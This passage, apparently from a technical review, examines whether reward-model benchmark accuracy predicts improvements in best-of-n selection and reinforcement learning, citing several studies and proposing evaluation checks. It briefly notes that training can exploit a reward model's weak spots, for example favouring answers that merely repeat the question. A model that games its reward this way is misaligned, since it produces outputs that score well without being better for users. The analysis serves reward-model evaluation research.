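The 8B head had higher benchmark accuracy but was 3.6 points worse at choosing among the 8B model's answers. The likelihood score got only 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, yet it chose among those answers about as well as the trained heads did. Across all captioning and question sets, a head's benchmark accuracy did not predict how much it improved the selected answers.

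The heads did not reduce hallucination in captions either. On average, 37% of the 2B and 8B models' default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 40% of the 8B head's picks. The researchers then retrained the 2B head on 3,462 pairs of outputs from these same models, in which automatic checks had labelled one output correct and the other incorrect. The hallucination rate among its picks was 32%, which was 5.1 points lower than for the default captions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). On prompts left out of its training, the reduction was 4.1 points. Perfect choices would have brought the overall rate down to 8%, so the retrained head achieved about a sixth of the possible gain. The same check labelled the training captions and measured the result, so the improvement shows fewer mentions of absent objects but not necessarily better captions.

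The retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Li and colleagues write that it scored lower on every reward benchmark, but in their detailed results its score on the reasoning part of a third benchmark rose from 53.3% to 53.9%. Retraining the 4B head on similar pairs raised its VL-RewardBench accuracy from 68.0% to 69.0%. Training on a language model's own errors can therefore improve selection without necessarily lowering benchmark accuracy.

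### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, whereas best-of-n depends only on the order. The usual methods make an answer more probable in proportion to how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt. If three answers score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but the language model gets almost no training signal.

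Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance makes this training slow, however accurate the reward model is. Reward variance is the variance of the scores across answers the language model is likely to write. Multiplying all scores by a constant would fix the example above, but it doesn't help a reward model that gives widely spread scores to unusual answers and nearly equal scores to common ones. Which answers are common depends on the language model, so the same reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another.

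In their main experiment, another reward model supplied the true scores, and the language model was Pythia-2.8B. They trained reward models on existing answer pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, on pairs of Pythia's own answers, or on mixtures of the two. They also compressed the true scores into a narrower range to make a reward model that ranks answers perfectly but has low variance. The table shows four of the reward models, with all scores normalised to the same scale.

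| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Accuracy on Pythia's own answers | Reward variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of them deliberately designed to have low reward variance, so it doesn't mean accuracy is generally harmful. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. In longer training, the true score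 levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and could start to fall.

Some scoring errors can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which the best answer had a true score of 1, a more common mediocre answer had 0.8, and all others had −1. Training on the true scores made the mediocre answer dominant, then stalled. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre answer −1 let training move straight to the best one, even though that mistake would lower held-out accuracy.

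### Studies that compare accuracy with results

The strongest evidence in favour of benchmark accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87. Accuracy was less informative in reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models, provided that they shared a lineage and a similar set of prompts with the language model they trained. Without that match, even high-scoring reward models often failed to help.

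In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to pick the training pairs for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on human comparisons predicted these votes best, with a correlation of 0.77, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and selecting the best of many measures makes its correlation look somewhat higher than it is.

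Other studies found much weaker links. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation, and similarly accurate reward models produced different language models. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy on one benchmark correlated at 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Ignoring errors in which the wrongly preferred answer still scored below the language model's average usually strengthened the correlations, but none rose above 0.4.

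*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) presents its benchmark as a better predictor of downstream performance than two other benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. All the paper's rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be with six reward models. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

The disagreement comes partly from how widely the reward models' accuracies varied, and partly from the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The 113 models in *RewardBench 2* varied widely in accuracy, whereas those in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76%. A narrower range lowers the correlation between accuracy and results. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 across a wide range of models, with the same scatter throughout. Among models whose accuracies vary only a quarter as much, it would be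 about 0.40. A team comparing two representations that are 2 points apart is also working within a narrow range, so accuracy is a weak guide to which will work better.

### Checks to run before relying on the difference

**The builder can remove or balance the suspected feature.** The builder can first fit a model on that feature alone to see how much accuracy it can explain. The next step is to split the test pairs by whether the feature favours the chosen option, and weight the two groups equally. In the padding example, the length model gets 100% of one group right and 0% of the other, so equal weighting lowers its accuracy from 90% to 50%. With 1,000 test pairs, the smaller group would have only 100, so this check may need extra pairs.

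The builder can also drop the feature and refit the model. To remove length from an embedding, the builder can predict each of the embedding's numbers from length by linear regression and keep only the residuals, although nonlinear traces of length will remain. If people care about the feature, removing it can make the reward worse, as the feeding robot showed.

Accuracy gains from added features need the same check. Oprea and Bâra's four hand-written features raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points on all ten of their models, but one was similarity to the prompt. If its weight is positive, best-of-n sampling could select answers that merely repeat the question.

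**One check is to test edited pairs that differ in one respect.** Some edits should make the answer worse, for example by changing a correct date. Others should change the wording or length but keep the quality the same. Li and colleagues made both kinds of edit to captions. Every scorer ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. When the edit kept the caption true, an ideal scorer would favour the original about half the time. The 2B head favoured it 51% of the time, the 8B head 29% and the likelihood score 91%, so the 8B head and the likelihood score were responding to something other than truth. Passing this test is not enough, because even the 2B head couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 real captions.

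It helps to test a reward model on options from a new source, ideally the language model whose answers it will score. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, one reward model's accuracy was 76.2% on UltraFeedback pairs but 58.7% on Pythia's answers. Reporting accuracy separately for each category also helps. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the later votes better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training exploits whatever the reward model judges badly.

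**Best-of-n selection can be tested with new human choices.** For each of several hundred new prompts, the team generates one pool of candidates, and each reward model picks one. People then choose between the two picks, shown in random order without the models' names. Prompts where the picks are identical need no label. An 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for one model's picks takes about 190 choices, and a 55% preference takes about 780. Repeating the test with 4, 16 and 64 candidates shows whether the picks get worse as selection gets stronger. A random candidate and the longest one are useful controls.

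If the scores will guide training, the team also needs a short training run with a control. When Li and colleagues trained a language model on pairs chosen by a reward head, its hallucination rate fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. Training on randomly chosen pairs lowered the rate to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the head.

Newly collected choices can still repeat the annotators' mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training and evaluation failures are correlated when both rely on human approval. If annotators chose long answers without checking the facts, new annotators who work the same way will approve the same long answers. At least some of the new judgments should come from people with the time and expertise to check the facts.
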